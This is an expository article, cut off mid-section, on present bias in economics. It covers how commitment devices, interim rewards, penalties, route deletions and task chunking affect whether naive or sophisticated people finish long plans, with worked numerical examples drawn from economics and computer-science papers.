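# Commitment devices and interim rewards for keeping people on a long plan

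## Why people abandon plans they chose, and two ways to keep them on course

Commitment devices and interim rewards are two ways to help people complete a long plan they chose for themselves. A commitment device is an arrangement a person accepts now that removes or penalises later options, such as a savings account that stays locked until December. An interim reward is one received partway through a plan. Economists study both as remedies for abandonment, which means quitting a plan before its final payoff. For example, a student might enrol on a two-year course, get through the easy first term and drop out as the hard examination approaches, even though the course has not changed.

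Quitting can be sensible, for example when a task turns out to be harder than it looked or when people don't know how long they will have to wait. It is harder to explain why people abandon a plan when they have learned nothing new.

### Discounting and the change of mind

The standard economic account of impatience is exponential discounting. A benefit t periods away counts for δᵗ of its full value, where δ, the long-run discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9 a year, a benefit of 100 counts as 90 when it is a year away and as 81 when it is two years away. Such a person is impatient, but their ranking of two options stays the same as the options approach, because the later of two dates a year apart always gets nine-tenths of the weight of the earlier one, however far away both dates are.

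Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and keeps reconsidering the plan. He proved that a consumer who discounts future consumption by how far away it is will keep confirming the original plan only if the discount rate is constant. In that case, a person deciding in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 would make the same choice in 1957. If the rate changes with distance, the person will generally want to revise the plan later.

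People predictably change their plans to put off unpleasant work. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on April 1 or eight hours on April 15. Asked in February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but on the morning of April 1 most people would put the job off.

The usual way to model this adds one number to exponential discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of the next, and Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied it to conflicts within a single person. Write uₜ for the pleasure or pain felt in period t. The person in period t then tries to maximise

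Uₜ = uₜ + βδuₜ₊₁ + βδ²uₜ₊₂ + βδ³uₜ₊₃ + …

The new term β, a number between 0 and 1, measures present bias, the extra weight a person puts on the present. The formula multiplies the weight on everything later by β, so a lower β means a stronger bias, and β = 1 gives exponential discounting again. Laibson plotted the case β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, in which the first four weights are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. Nearly all of the drop comes between now and the next period, and the person is nearly patient about delays after that.

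For example, suppose a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can choose between 60 on day 10 and 100 on day 11. On day 0 both rewards are in the future, so the person halves both, compares 30 with 50, and prefers to wait for the 100. The same holds every day through day 9. On day 10 the smaller reward is immediate and counts in full, while the larger one is still halved, so the person compares 60 with 50 and takes the 60. With these values, the person would switch for any day-10 reward between 50 and 100. If it were below 50, they would still wait for the 100, and if it were above 100, they would have preferred it from the start.

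The April job works the same way, with unpleasant work in place of rewards. On April 1, the seven hours count in full and the eight later hours count as 8β, so the person delays whenever β is below 0.875, which takes only a fairly mild bias.

### Who sees it coming

A long plan involves several such choices in a row, so it matters whether people can predict their own behaviour. Suppose a student has an essay to write. Taking notes on Monday requires 10 units of effort, and writing on Tuesday requires 60. On Wednesday she gets a reward worth 100. Missing a day ends the plan. As before, let β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

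On Monday the plan is worth −10 + 0.5 × (−60 + 100) = +10, so starting looks worthwhile. On Tuesday she has to do the writing immediately but the reward still comes later, so the plan is worth −60 + 0.5 × 100 = −10 and she would rather stop. A student with no present bias would value the plan at +30 on Monday and +40 on Tuesday, and would finish.

A naive person does not foresee that they will be present-biased later. On Monday, the naive student wants to write the essay on Tuesday, so she expects that she will. She takes the notes, quits on Tuesday, and has wasted 10 units of effort. A sophisticated person foresees their bias. The sophisticated student knows on Monday that she would stop on Tuesday, so she never takes the notes. The essay goes unwritten, but she wastes no effort.

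O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002), in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects*, found the same division in a more general model, where a project has two stages, no deadline, and a benefit v in every period after it is finished. Sophisticated people in the model either finish or never start, while naive people can start and then stall. Each day, a naive person compares doing a stage that takes effort k now with doing it tomorrow. Doing it now brings one extra period of benefit, which they value at βv, but they feel the effort at full weight instead of at weight β, a difference of (1 − β)k. When δ is close to 1, they therefore put the stage off once k reaches βv/(1 − β), intending to do it tomorrow, and the next day they make the same comparison and put it off again. At β = 0.9, the threshold is nine periods' worth of benefit.

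People put off the stage that takes the most effort, so a hard stage at the beginning stops a naive person from starting, while a hard stage at the end lets them start but keeps them from finishing. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's extreme example, a project takes a thousand days at effort 8 and one day at effort 16. If the hard day comes last, a naive person might work all thousand easy days and never finish.

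Real people are probably somewhere between the two types. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a partially naive person, who knows about the bias but underestimates it. Their 1999 paper cites alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs (schemes for saving money for the holiday) as evidence of sophistication. Many smokers, however, repeatedly fail to quit while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow.

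### Binding the later self

The idea that a person can gain by giving up options entered economics twice at almost the same time. Strotz's paper, in a journal volume dated 1955–1956, opens with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him fast, and it describes people who pay to "precommit" their later selves. Strotz himself chose to draw his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (June 1956) applied the idea to opponents. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller then has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. In a short retrospective, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling reported that he had applied the same strategy to problems of self-management.

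Only Strotz's use counts as a commitment device in the sense relevant to abandonment. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) define a commitment device as an arrangement that penalizes some later choices, or even rules them out, and is meant to help people keep to plans they might otherwise break. This excludes arrangements aimed at a rival or a spouse, as well as buying a concert ticket early merely to get a seat. They also grade devices from hard to soft. A savings account that forfeits interest after a missed deposit is hard, while an ordinary account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft, since the only penalty for spending the money on something else is psychological.

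For the student, a hard device could be a penalty of 15 that she incurs immediately if she quits on Tuesday. Writing the essay is still worth −10 to her that day, but quitting is now worth −15, so she writes it. The sophisticated student would gladly accept this penalty on Monday, because it turns a plan she would not have started into one worth +10. The naive student has no reason to want the penalty, because she expects to write the essay anyway. If there is any chance that she will fall ill on Tuesday, she has a reason to refuse it. So a person has to be at least partly sophisticated to seek out a commitment device.

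A partially sophisticated person may choose a penalty that is too small to keep her on course. If the student believes that her β on Tuesday will be 0.55, she expects going on to be worth −5 and thinks a penalty of 8 will be more than enough. On Tuesday going on is worth −10, so she quits, pays the 8, and is worse off than she would have been without the commitment. Bryan and colleagues describe a runner who promises to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile session. If running turns out to be bad enough, she walks and also loses the money.

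Few people buy such devices. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, list as an open problem why pure commitment is so rare in markets and why people will usually pay so little for it. One explanation is naivety, and another, from Strotz, is that people are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will pay to keep their options open. The difference matters to anyone running a scheme, because people who decline out of uncertainty may well be right to, but if the reason is naivety, those who decline include many of the people the device was meant for.

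It is also debatable whether a person's earlier plan should override their later wishes. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" to "present-biased" because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake. Bryan and colleagues point out that a runner in mid-run may know how painful running is better than she did at home, where she had half forgotten. Strotz suggested trusting people's judgement about their own future as long as none of the dates involved is near. That rule is workable unless the later self has learned something relevant since making the plan.

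### Moving part of the reward forward

An interim reward raises the value of going on and requires no foresight from the person who receives it. The student quits on Tuesday because the effort is immediate and the whole reward is a day away. If 30 of the 100 arrives on Tuesday, as soon as she hands in the essay, going on is worth −60 + 30 + 0.5 × 70 = +5, and she finishes whether she is naive or sophisticated. She still gets 100 in all, so this is a total-preserving shift, which changes when a reward is paid but not the total paid for finishing. The original schedule, with everything paid on Wednesday, is an end reward. A schedule is front-loaded if it pays more of a fixed total early and back-loaded if it pays more of it late.

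Adding money or dividing the task differently can look much the same in practice. A bonus of 30 on top of the 100 may keep the student going, but so would a larger end reward, and an observer can't learn anything about timing from her response. She also finishes if she does some of Tuesday's writing on Monday, so that the effort is 25 on Monday and 45 on Tuesday, even though the full 100 still comes on Wednesday. More generally, in O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-project model, naive people are most likely to finish when a fixed total effort is split equally between the stages.

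The table sets out the student's choice on Tuesday under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Value of going on | Value of quitting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | −60 + 0.5 × 100 = −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Penalty of 15 for quitting | −10 | −15 | +5 |
| End reward raised to 130 | −60 + 0.5 × 130 = +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Effort divided as 25 and 45 | −45 + 0.5 × 100 = +5 | 0 | +5 |
| 30 of the 100 moved to the essay | −60 + 30 + 0.5 × 70 = +5 | 0 | +5 |
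| 30 of the 100 moved to the notes; a quitter keeps it | −60 + 0.5 × 70 = −25 | 0 | −25 |
| 30 of the 100 moved to the notes; a quitter repays it at once | −25 | −30 | +5 |

The sixth arrangement moves part of the reward earlier without changing the total, and it backfires. Paying 30 for the notes makes starting more attractive but leaves a smaller reward for finishing. O'Donoghue and Rabin also conclude that, when the total benefit is fixed, a person who receives part of it on partial completion is less likely to complete the project. Bringing a reward forward therefore helps when it arrives at the step where people quit, but can do harm when it arrives before that step.

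These calculations use costs and benefits as people feel them, whereas most real schemes pay cash, a difference Ericson and Laibson stress. Someone with money in the bank has little reason to care whether a fully expected pay cheque arrives on Friday or Monday, because they can spend money before the cheque comes. Earlier cash should therefore matter most to people who are short of money or who take pleasure in the payment itself.

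### What to ask of any scheme

A result about timing is hard to interpret unless we know whether the scheme moved the reward, a penalty, a deadline or the work, and many schemes move two of these together. In the student's case, five different changes each produce the same +5, so we cannot tell from her finishing alone which change caused it.

The total that the designers held fixed also matters. If they fixed the sum for each person who finishes, paying part of it early can raise total spending, because some of the people paid will quit. A sponsor who pays 100 students 30 each for their notes, 60 of whom then quit, has spent 1,800 on students who never wrote the essay. Paying the same sum earlier also raises its present value. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, 100 paid a month sooner is worth about 0.4 more, which is trivial in a scheme lasting weeks but adds up over several years.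 O'Donoghue and Rabin note that re-timing costs and benefits cannot change the behaviour of people without present bias if the present value stays the same. If people respond to such a change, that is some evidence of present bias, provided a shortage of cash does not explain it.

Whether quitters must repay the early payment can reverse the result, as the last two rows of the table show. The student is more likely to quit if she can keep the 30. If she must repay it, the early payment becomes a commitment device, with repayment as the penalty for quitting.

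We still need to know which groups responded, because the average can stay flat while naive people finish more often and others finish less often. Take-up, the share of people offered a scheme who accept it, also complicates the comparison, because people who already know they need a penalty are more likely to volunteer for one.

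## Where along a project the reward should fall

The student's essay had only two steps, and the hard one came last. Many projects are hardest in the middle, which gives a sponsor more choices about when to pay. Suppose a project takes three days and requires effort of 1 on the first day, 8 on the second and 1 on the third. The sponsor pays a total of 12 to anyone who finishes. As before, δ is 1, so only present bias matters. The sponsor makes each payment on the same day as the effort that earns it, and people who quit keep what they have already received.

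### A project with its hard step in the middle

Each day, a person counts that day's effort and payment in full, multiplies all later effort and payment by β, and continues if the sum is zero or more. The end reward, written (0, 0, 12), pays nothing for the first two steps and 12 for the third. The first table shows the value of continuing to the end under this schedule and under three others that pay the same total at different times.

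| Payments | At step one | At step two | At step three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 12) | −1 + β(−8 − 1 + 12) = −1 + 3β | −8 + β(−1 + 12) = −8 + 11β | −1 + 12 = 11 |
| (0, 6, 6) | −1 + β(−8 + 6 − 1 + 6) = −1 + 3β | −8 + 6 + β(−1 + 6) = −2 + 5β | −1 + 6 = 5 |
| (4, 4, 4) | −1 + 4 + β(−8 + 4 − 1 + 4) = 3 − β | −8 + 4 + β(−1 + 4) = −4 + 3β | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| (1, 8, 3) | −1 + 1 + β(−8 + 8 − 1 + 3) = 2β | −8 + 8 + β(−1 + 3) = 2β | −1 + 3 = 2 |

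Anyone who reaches step three will complete it, so whether a person finishes depends on the first two steps. The second table lists the values at steps one and two for four naive people.

| Payments | β = 1 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 12) | 2, then 3: finishes | 1.4, then 0.8: finishes | 0.5, then −2.5: quits at step two | −0.1: never starts |
| (0, 6, 6) | 2, then 3: finishes | 1.4, then 2: finishes | 0.5, then 0.5: finishes | −0.1: never starts |
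| (4, 4, 4) | 2, then −1: takes 4 and quits | 2.2, then −1.6: takes 4 and quits | 2.5, then −2.5: takes 4 and quits | 2.7, then −3.1: takes 4 and quits |
| (1, 8, 3) | 2, then 2: finishes | 1.6, then 1.6: finishes | 1, then 1: finishes | 0.6, then 0.6: finishes |

Moving 6 of the reward to the hard step keeps the person with β = 0.5 from giving up, because on the second day that 6 counts in full instead of as 3. It doesn't help the person with β = 0.3, who gives up on the first day, when both payments are still in the future.

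The equal split is the worst of the four, although it may look the fairest. Once people have collected 4 for an effort of 1, they can earn only 8 more for an effort of 9. Even someone with no present bias gains more by quitting then (3) than by finishing (2). Unless the sponsor can recover payments from quitters, it spends 16 on four people and gets no finished project.

Under (1, 8, 3), each of the first two payments exactly covers that day's effort, and the surplus of 2 comes at the end. Going on is therefore worth 2β at both steps, which is positive however strong the bias. To get the same people to finish with an end reward alone, the sponsor would have to offer 1 + 8/β, which is 17 for the person with β = 0.5 and almost 28 for the person with β = 0.3. However, (1, 8, 3) requires the sponsor to know how hard each step is. If the second step really takes 9, going on at that step is worth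 only −1 + 2β, and the person with β = 0.3 takes the first payment and quits.

A commitment device helps a narrower group. Under the end reward, people finish unaided if −8 + 11β is at least zero, so β must be at least 8/11, or about 0.73. They want to start only if −1 + 3β is at least zero, so β must be at least 1/3. A device offered on the first morning can therefore help only people with β from 1/3 up to 8/11. People below 1/3 would refuse it because they don't want the finished project enough to begin that day. Naive people within the range may also refuse, as the naive student would. An offer made the day before would help more people, because all the effort is then in the future and the whole project is worth 2β to everyone.

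### When every reward comes a step late

These results depend on people feeling a reward in the same period as the effort. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) instead assumes that the reward always comes later than the effort, which reverses the advice.

The model represents a project as a task graph. Each point is a state of progress, and each arrow is a task that takes some effort and leads from one state to another. The arrows never form a loop, but there may be many routes from the start to the goal. At each state, a person adds the full effort of the next task on each route to β times the effort of all the tasks after it. They pick the route with the lowest total, do its first task, and then calculate again. The people in the model are naive, and δ is 1.

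In one of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a person with β = 0.5 can choose a route whose three tasks take 16, 2 and 2 units of effort. The other two routes both begin with a task of 8, followed by either two more tasks of 8 or a task of 2 and then one of 16. At the start, the three routes seem to take 18, 16 and 17 units, so the person sets out to do three tasks of 8. After the first task, the remaining two tasks of 8 seem to take 12 units, while the tasks of 2 and 16 seem to take only 10. The person switches, and the project ends up taking 26 units, when the first route would have taken 20.

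Kleinberg and Oren model abandonment by putting a reward at the goal and letting people quit whenever the perceived cost exceeds β times the reward. They apply β even if the reward comes immediately after the last task. Suppose two tasks cost 1 and 4, the reward is 7 and β is 0.5. At the start, the tasks seem to cost 3 (1 + 0.5 × 4) and the reward seems worth 3.5, so the person begins. After the first task, the second seems to cost its full 4 while the reward still seems worth 3.5, so the person quits.

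If there is only one route, bringing part of this reward forward can't help. Before the person reaches an early payment, it counts at β times its size, as it would at the goal. Once they have collected it, it no longer gives them a reason to go on. Moving 3 of the 7 to the halfway point leaves the value of starting at 0.5 but lowers the value of the second task from −0.5 to −2.

The same thing happens to the three-step project if each payment comes a step late. At step two, the (0, 6, 6) schedule is now worth −8 + β(6 − 1 + 6) = −8 + 11β, no better than the end reward. The (1, 8, 3) schedule is worse, at −8 + 10β, so people with β between 8/11 and 0.8 now quit, though they would have finished for an end reward.

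Which assumption fits a real scheme depends on how quickly payment follows effort and how long "the present" lasts for the person. Cash at the end of a gym session is closer to the first case, and a bank transfer at the end of the month is closer to the second. If δ is below 1, an earlier payment has a slight advantage even in the second case.

### What interim rewards can do where routes branch

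Most projects can be done in more than one order, so an interim reward can change which order a person chooses. Kleinberg and Oren describe a three-week course in which a student with β = 0.5 must complete two small projects. Her effort in a week is 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing is worth 16, which she perceives as 8.

She does nothing in the first week. At the start of the second, doing one project now and one next week seems to take 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 units of effort. Leaving both until the last week seems to take 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so she waits. In the last week the two projects take 9, which is more than 8, so she drops the course. If the instructor requires the first project by the end of week two, she does one project in each of the last two weeks and passes.

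An interim reward would work here too. Suppose she receives 2 of the 16 at the end of week two if she has finished one project by then. Doing a project in week two is still worth −6 + 8 = 2 to her, because she would collect the full 16. Waiting is now worth only −5.5 + 7 = 1.5, because she would lose the 2, so she does the project. In the last week she faces a cost of 4 for a reward she perceives as 7. The payment works even though it comes a step late. It makes delay less attractive, which it could not do if there were only one route.

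Some projects have no suitable point for an interim reward. In an example from *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2018), a man with β = 1/3 will get a reward of 1 for washing a car, and the effort required is i/50 on day i because the car keeps getting dirtier. He always prefers to do it tomorrow, and on day 50 he gives up. A deadline on day 16 solves the problem, since the effort is then 0.32 and the reward seems worth 0.33 to him. Interim rewards don't help, because the only states before the goal are days on which he has not yet washed the car, and paying him for reaching one of those would reward delay. If the job can wait until day 60, no arrangement of rewards works for less than 3.6. The sponsor could pay only for a wash by day 16, but that would be a deadline.

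### How hard it is to find the cheapest arrangement

Kleinberg and Oren left open how to place rewards so that a person reaches the goal for the smallest total payout. Within months, Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) proved in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* that this problem is NP-hard. A method that solved every case quickly would also yield fast methods for many other problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

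The answer could depend on what counts as spending, so Tang and colleagues considered three sets of rules in their 2017 version. One allows only positive rewards, some of which may go unclaimed. Another requires the person to claim every reward. The last also allows negative rewards, or charges, and adds up the sizes of both. The problem is NP-hard in all three cases for any β below 1. They also give a fast method that works under all three sets of rules. It finds the steps that a large enough reward could persuade the person to take, then picks the shortest route made up of such steps and places rewards along it. The total is at most 2n times the smallest possible, where n is the number of states. For a project with 20 states, this guarantees only that the sponsor will spend no more than 40 times the minimum.

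Albers and Kraft counted only the rewards that the person actually collects, which is closer to how a sponsor keeps accounts. This makes the problem even harder, since just deciding whether some arrangement of rewards gets the project done without the sponsor paying anything is NP-hard for any β strictly between 0 and 1. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee to come within any fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost, because any multiple of zero is zero and the method would have to recognise every project that could be done for free.

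Albers and Kraft also studied closing off routes and paying a single reward at the goal. A fast method can find a sufficient reward within 1 + √n times the minimum, and they proved that guaranteeing less than √n/3 times the minimum is NP-hard. Closing routes is therefore hard to plan well, but it allows some guarantee, which placing rewards does not.

These results concern the worst possible project. Fomin and Strømme (2019), in *Time-inconsistent Planning*, point out that cases in practice need not be so hard. Checking whether a given arrangement works is also quick, so someone running a course with a dozen stages can try a few. But the proofs show that no simple rule, such as always giving the reward halfway through, can be right for every branching project.

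### Rewards that nobody collects

Someone can get a project done without paying for it, because a naive person may work towards a reward and never reach it. In another Albers and Kraft example, Alice offers Bob 10 if he washes her car, at a cost of 1, and then mows her lawn, at a cost of 6. She only cares about the car. With β = 1/3, Bob values the whole deal at −1 + (−6 + 10)/3 = 1/3, so he washes the car. When it is time to mow the lawn, he values finishing at −6 + 10/3, or about −2.7, so he stops. Alice has a clean car and owes him nothing. If she had paid for the wash alone, with the same delay before payment, she would have had to offer 3.

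Kleinberg and Oren foresaw such "exploitive" solutions and suggested allowing rewards only where the person will actually collect them, a rule that Tang and colleagues later included among their three. The end reward in the three-step project is also exploitive, even if no one intends it, because the person with β = 0.5 does the first step and receives nothing. A sponsor who only needed the first step would have no reason to change the schedule. Anyone judging a scheme by its cost should also look at how much unpaid work the quitters did.

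A penalty can also work without being charged, in which case the person loses nothing. In the three-week course, a fee of 1 for doing no project in week two raises the perceived cost of waiting from 5.5 to 6.5. Doing a project seems to cost 6, so the student does it and never pays the fee. *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) gives a general method for setting such fees. It works backwards from the end of a chosen route, putting a fee on every turning that leaves the route, just large enough to make leaving look worse than staying.

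Fees are at least as powerful as closing routes, because a large enough fee closes a route. Albers and Kraft proved that closing routes can require a reward up to 1/β times the smallest that works with fees, or twice as large when β = 0.5. Fees are also easier to plan, since a fast method comes within a factor of 2 of the best result. These results assume that the designer knows β. Albers and Kraft (2017) found in *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* that when a person's β varies unpredictably over time, no fast method can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the best, under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP.

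### Guiding people by changing the project

Options can also motivate people who never take them up. Kleinberg and Oren give the example of someone who starts the violin only because they expect to become a concert performer. When the time comes to get serious, the work looks too hard, so they settle for playing as a hobby and still enjoy it.

Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024) treat this as a design problem in *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* A supervisor wants a doctoral student to finish her degree and to do one particular piece of research on the way. The student has β = 1/3, so she perceives the degree, which is worth 24, as worth 8. After a first project that takes 6 units of effort, she can do three projects of 2 units each. Or she can do a project of 1 unit, followed either by the supervisor's favourite, which takes 6, or by two others, which take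 3 and 7.

At the start, the route with three small projects seems to cost exactly 8, so she enrols. After the first project, she switches to the project costing 1, because finishing by that route now seems to cost 3, while the remaining small projects seem to cost 3⅓. She then switches again, choosing the pair of projects costing 3 and 7 over the supervisor's favourite, which costs 6, because the pair seems to cost 5⅓.

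The supervisor should remove only the pair costing 3 and 7. The student still enrols because of the three small projects, then drifts away from them and does the favourite. If the supervisor left her only the desired route, she would never enrol, because from the start that route seems to cost 6 + (1 + 6)/3 = 8⅓. Belova and colleagues showed that finding such a small set of deletions is hard in general, even when there is only one prescribed task. It becomes manageable if every route is short and few deletions are needed, or if the project has few places where routes split and rejoin.

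Adding a task can also help. In an example from *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026), an engineer with β = 0.5 is building software for a reward of 36, which he perceives as 18. A thorough route has three tasks that cost 10 each, including an evaluation that his team leader considers essential. The tasks on a simplified route cost 10, 8 and 8, and those on a shortcut cost 10, 2 and 10. The engineer takes the shortcut, which he perceives as costing 16. If the team leader removes the shortcut, the engineer takes the simplified route, at a perceived cost of 18, because the thorough one seems to cost 20.

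She then adds a small task, costing 1, that leads from the simplified route to the point just before the evaluation. After his first task, going through the evaluation seems to cost 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 11, while finishing the simplified route seems to cost 12, so he switches and completes the evaluation. He spends 31 in total, although at the start he was unwilling to take the thorough route for 30.

For the general problem, Belova and colleagues give a method for finding the fewest changes, counting additions and deletions together. The method is fast when the task graph is close to a branching tree and the possible routes have few distinct total costs. Neither condition alone is enough, since the problem stays NP-hard even on graphs that are very close to trees.

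The engineer gets his reward and the student gets her degree, so these cases are less troubling than the unrewarded car wash. But both plans work only if the person misjudges what they will do next. An engineer who foresaw the switch would put the effort of starting at 10 + 0.5 × 21 = 20.5 and refuse.

### People who foresee their own bias

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) studies sophisticated people in the same task graphs. Sophisticated people work backwards from the goal, predicting what they would do at each state, and then choose among the routes they would actually follow. Here too they never start and then quit, so a sponsor can't get free work out of them by offering a reward they will never reach.

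Sophisticated people also waste far less effort when a job has to be done eventually. Suppose β is 0.5 and the effort a job takes grows 1.9 times for each day of delay. A naive person always prefers to do it tomorrow, and after ten days the job takes about 613 times as much effort as it did at first. A sophisticated person never puts more than 1/β times the minimum effort into any project, which here is twice the minimum.

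Foresight changes how rewards work in odd ways, though. In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, a person with β = 0.5 does a first task that takes 3 units of effort. They can then finish immediately with another 3 units, or delay and need 5 units to finish. If the reward is worth 9 units, they know they would not finish after a delay, because 5 is more than half of 9. They would therefore finish immediately, which makes starting just worthwhile: −3 + 0.5 × (−3 + 9) = 0.

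If a sponsor raises the reward from 9 to 10, the person refuses to start, because the late version becomes acceptable and they know they would put off the second task. Starting is then worth −3 + 0.5 × (−5 + 10) = −0.5. With a reward of 11, they would start.

People who expect to give in later may also take a reward too early. Suppose a person with β = 0.5 can take 10 today, 18 tomorrow or 32 the day after. Tomorrow, they will prefer 18 immediately to 32 a day later, which they will value at only 16. A sophisticated person foresees this and takes the 10 today, because 18 tomorrow is worth only 9 to them now. A naive person plans to wait for the 32 but gives in tomorrow and takes the 18. Raising the last payment to 37 would make both wait for it, since half of 37 is more than 18. Kleinberg and colleagues found that in longer versions a sophisticated person may collect a vanishingly small share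 of what is available, while a naive person always gets at least β times the maximum.

Kleinberg and colleagues compared the smallest total reward that gets sophisticated people to a goal when the designer can close routes, when the designer can place interim rewards, and when there is only an end reward on the unchanged project. Closing routes never needs a larger total than interim rewards, and interim rewards never need a larger total than the end reward alone. In some projects, interim rewards need almost twice the total that closing routes needs. Closing routes is also easy to plan for sophisticated people, because the best result is always a single route and a fast method finds it.

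That order holds only if every reward comes one step after the effort. The three-step project has only one route, so the only option to close off is quitting, which these models always allow. If payments arrive with the effort, a sophisticated person with β = 0.5 finishes for a total of 12 under (1, 8, 3), but would need 17 if the reward came only at the end.

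## Dividing a task and its reward among people who differ in patience

The schedules so far were mostly fitted to one person whose β the sponsor knew, but a teacher or an employer usually has to set one plan for a whole group. Kleinberg and Oren worked out a simple case in which β is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Everyone faces the same task, which takes 0.5 units of effort and earns a reward of 1. As in their task graphs, the reward comes one step after the work is done. None of it can be given earlier, so the designer can only divide the effort into steps, one per period.

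### One task for a mixed group

If the task is a single step, a person does it when β × 1 is at least 0.5, so 50 per cent of people finish.

Now suppose the first step takes x and the second takes 0.5 − x. At the second step, people compare 0.5 − x with β. At the first, the second step's effort is still in the future along with the reward, so they compare x with β × (1 − (0.5 − x)), which is β(0.5 + x). The lowest β that will get someone through each step is therefore:

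- first step: x/(0.5 + x)
- second step: 0.5 − x

Raising x makes the first step harder to accept and the second easier. The best x makes the two limits equal, which gives x = √0.5 − 0.5, or about 0.207, and leaves 0.293 for the second step. A person then needs a β of at least 0.293 to accept either step, and about 71 per cent of people finish.

The first step has to be easier because a person at the start still has the second step's effort of 0.293 ahead of them. They are working for a net gain of 1 − 0.293 = 0.707, whereas at the second step they are working for the full 1. With the same β, they will put up with only 0.707 times as much effort at the first step. The best division, 0.207 and then 0.293, matches this ratio, so everyone who starts also finishes. With two equal steps of 0.25, 67 per cent of people finish, because some who would have started on 0.207 refuse 0.25. Making the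 first step too easy is worse. With steps of 0.1 and 0.4, 83 per cent start but only 60 per cent finish, and the other 23 per cent work without getting the reward.

O'Donoghue and Rabin's advice to divide the effort equally was for people choosing between working today and working tomorrow. The effort required in later stages hardly affects that choice. Here people choose between continuing and quitting, so later effort makes continuing less attractive.

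If a task takes total effort c and has reward r, dividing it into k well-chosen steps makes the share of people who finish (1 − c/r) to the power 1/k. When c is half of r, three steps of 0.130, 0.164 and 0.206 bring that share to 79 per cent, and ten steps bring it to 93 per cent.

### Chunks that nobody enforces

Halpern and Saraf (2023), in *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, extended this idea to projects with several routes. A designer only suggests how to divide a task into chunks, as a teacher might suggest writing an essay in three parts without grading the parts. After any chunk, the person can switch to another route.

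When the task lies on the route that takes the least effort, each chunk should be 1/(1 − β) times as large as the one before. For a person with β = 0.5, two chunks should take one third and two thirds of the effort, and three should take one seventh, two sevenths and four sevenths. Dividing the task into k chunks this way makes the person act like someone with a weaker bias facing the undivided task. Their effective β rises to 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ, so 0.5 becomes 0.75 with two chunks and 0.875 with three. The same formula accounts for Kleinberg and Oren's figure of 71 per cent, since with two steps, a person with β = 0.293 behaves like someone with β = 0.5 facing the whole task at once.

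The rule changes when the person can't be persuaded to take the route with the least total work. In one of Halpern and Saraf's examples, a person with β = 0.5 is drawn to the route with the most work of three. The route with the least work begins with a task of 65 units, which is too much for the person even when split into three chunks. The middle route begins with a task of 14 units. Chunks of 2, 4 and 8 just fail, because the person leaves before the last one, but chunks of 3.55, 3.55 and 6.9 succeed. During the early chunks, the person still imagines finishing by the route with the least work, so the work ahead looks lighter and they will accept larger chunks now.

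For a single task where the only alternative is quitting, a mixed group poses little difficulty, because a division that keeps the most biased person also keeps everyone with a milder bias. When there are several routes, people may want to switch to different ones. Halpern and Saraf give a fast method for two levels of bias, and another for any number of levels if everyone takes the same route. The second method starts with the last chunk, makes it as large as every type of person will accept, and works backwards. Halpern and Saraf leave open the case of a branching project where β varies continuously across people.

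They also assume that stopping and restarting takes no effort, which makes extra chunks harmless. If restarting took even a little effort, adding chunks beyond some point would do damage.

### A model of steady progress

Halpern and Saraf did not attach part of the reward to each chunk, but left that step for later work. Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima (2023) studied it in *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias* for a narrower kind of job, in which a person accumulates progress towards a goal within a fixed time, such as exercising for 30 hours in a month.

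Making progress Δ in one period takes effort Δ to the power α, where α is greater than 1. Cramming is therefore inefficient. For example, exercising for ten hours in one day is harder than exercising for one hour on each of ten days. The other assumptions are the same as in the task-graph model, including that the reward comes one step late.

The formulas are simplest when α = 2, so that effort is the square of progress. If n periods remain after today, a person does a share β/(n + β) of the outstanding work today. Someone with no present bias spreads the work evenly, while a biased person leaves too much for the end. A person gives up when the square of the outstanding work exceeds R(n + β), where R is the reward.

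For each job length and α, there is a threshold for β below which some combinations of goal and reward will lead people to start and then quit. People above the threshold either finish the job or never start it, whatever the goal and reward. With α = 2, the threshold is 0.618 for a job of two periods and about 0.54 for a hundred, and it falls slowly towards 0.5 as jobs get longer. It is higher when α is close to 1, because catching up at the last minute then looks easy and people put off more. Anyone with a β below about 0.37 is at risk of starting and then quitting, whatever α is.

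### When to pay once and when to split

Suppose a job lasts two days, with α = 2, δ = 1 and a total reward of 1. The sponsor wants as much progress as possible and sets only goals that the person will reach.

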